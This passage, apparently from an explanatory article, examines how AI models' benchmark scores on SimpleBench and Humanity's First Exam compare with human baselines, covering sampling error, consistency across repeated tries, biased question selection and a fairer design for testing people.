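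The data behind the original claim did not establish that people in general did better than Claude Fable. On 200 questions, a lead of 1.8 points is less than four questions, and nine people are a small sample. If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the average of people like these would run from about 76% to 91%. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would run from about 80% to 88%. Claude Fable's score is inside both intervals.

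By the same reasoning, a model that scores 85% hasn't been shown to be better than people. SimpleBench averages each model's score over five runs, which removes much of the luck in any one run, but the comparison still depends on which questions and people were chosen. When many models take a test, the first to pass a given score is likely to have been a little lucky with the questions. Since 83.7% is a group's score, some of the nine people may well have scored higher than the model that passed it.

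Scoring above the human baseline is still informative, because the creators chose questions that favoured people. A model that matches people on such a test has largely lost a weakness that earlier models had. The creators were right to withdraw their claim that people beat every model, since a single higher-scoring model makes it false. Claiming that models are better than people at everyday reasoning would require more human participants, results for each question, and questions that weren't chosen to exploit models' weaknesses.

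### Right once or right every time?

Two test-takers can also have the same average but differ in consistency. Suppose one model always gets the same 90% of questions right, while another has a 90% chance of getting any question right on each try. If a question counts only when four tries in a row are right, the first model still scores 90%, but the second scores about 66%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google DeepMind benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly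 on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 85.8% on families. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. Claude Fable 5.2, which was outside the top five, scored 73.7% on families.

These family scores are much better than independent mistakes would produce. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each try would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The models' mistakes must therefore cluster in certain families, leaving most families with none. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that the researchers so calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families. With only 136 families, the interval for a score like GPT-6.2 Astra's could extend as much as 4 or 5 points either side.

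People don't seem to have taken the same repeated test. Faisal reports that four raters answered each original question and averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

| | Top five models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Single tries | 96% to 98%, on all 544 questions | 90.8%, on the original questions |
| All 16 answers in a family right | 85.8% on average | No comparable score |

These data can't settle whether people are more consistent than the models. The models' 85.8% is the share of families in which they got all 16 answers right, while the raters' 90.8% is their accuracy on single tries. On single tries, the closest thing to a matched comparison, the models scored higher. If people had an independent 90.8% chance of being right on every try, they would get all 16 answers right in only about 21% of families. If each person always gave the same answer and did equally well on every variant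 in a family, the figure would be 90.8%. The models' 85.8% lies between the two.

The models' lead on single tries is more striking because the researchers chose questions by two rules that favoured people. They kept an original question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required at least three of the four raters to get it right, so the raters' average on the kept questions could not fall below 75%. Raters with an 87% chance of answering each candidate question correctly would score about 91% on those that passed the second rule.

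But the raters may have made different kinds of mistakes from the models. A person who miscounts mugs can usually count again and get it right, while a model that misreads an image may misread it every time. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Because each rater made only one attempt, we can't tell which of their mistakes were slips and which were on questions they couldn't do.

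People remember their earlier answers, whereas a model starts afresh each time, so asking both the same question four times wouldn't be a fair test of consistency. A better design would give each person all four variants once, spread over several days and mixed with other questions, and count the families in which that person got every variant right. The same person should answer all four, because combining different people's answers would measure how much people differ instead of how consistent each one is. Researchers could then score models on the same families with one try per variant. If answers were independent, a model with a 97% chance of getting each variant right would pass about 89% of families, and a person with a 90.8% chance would pass about 68%.
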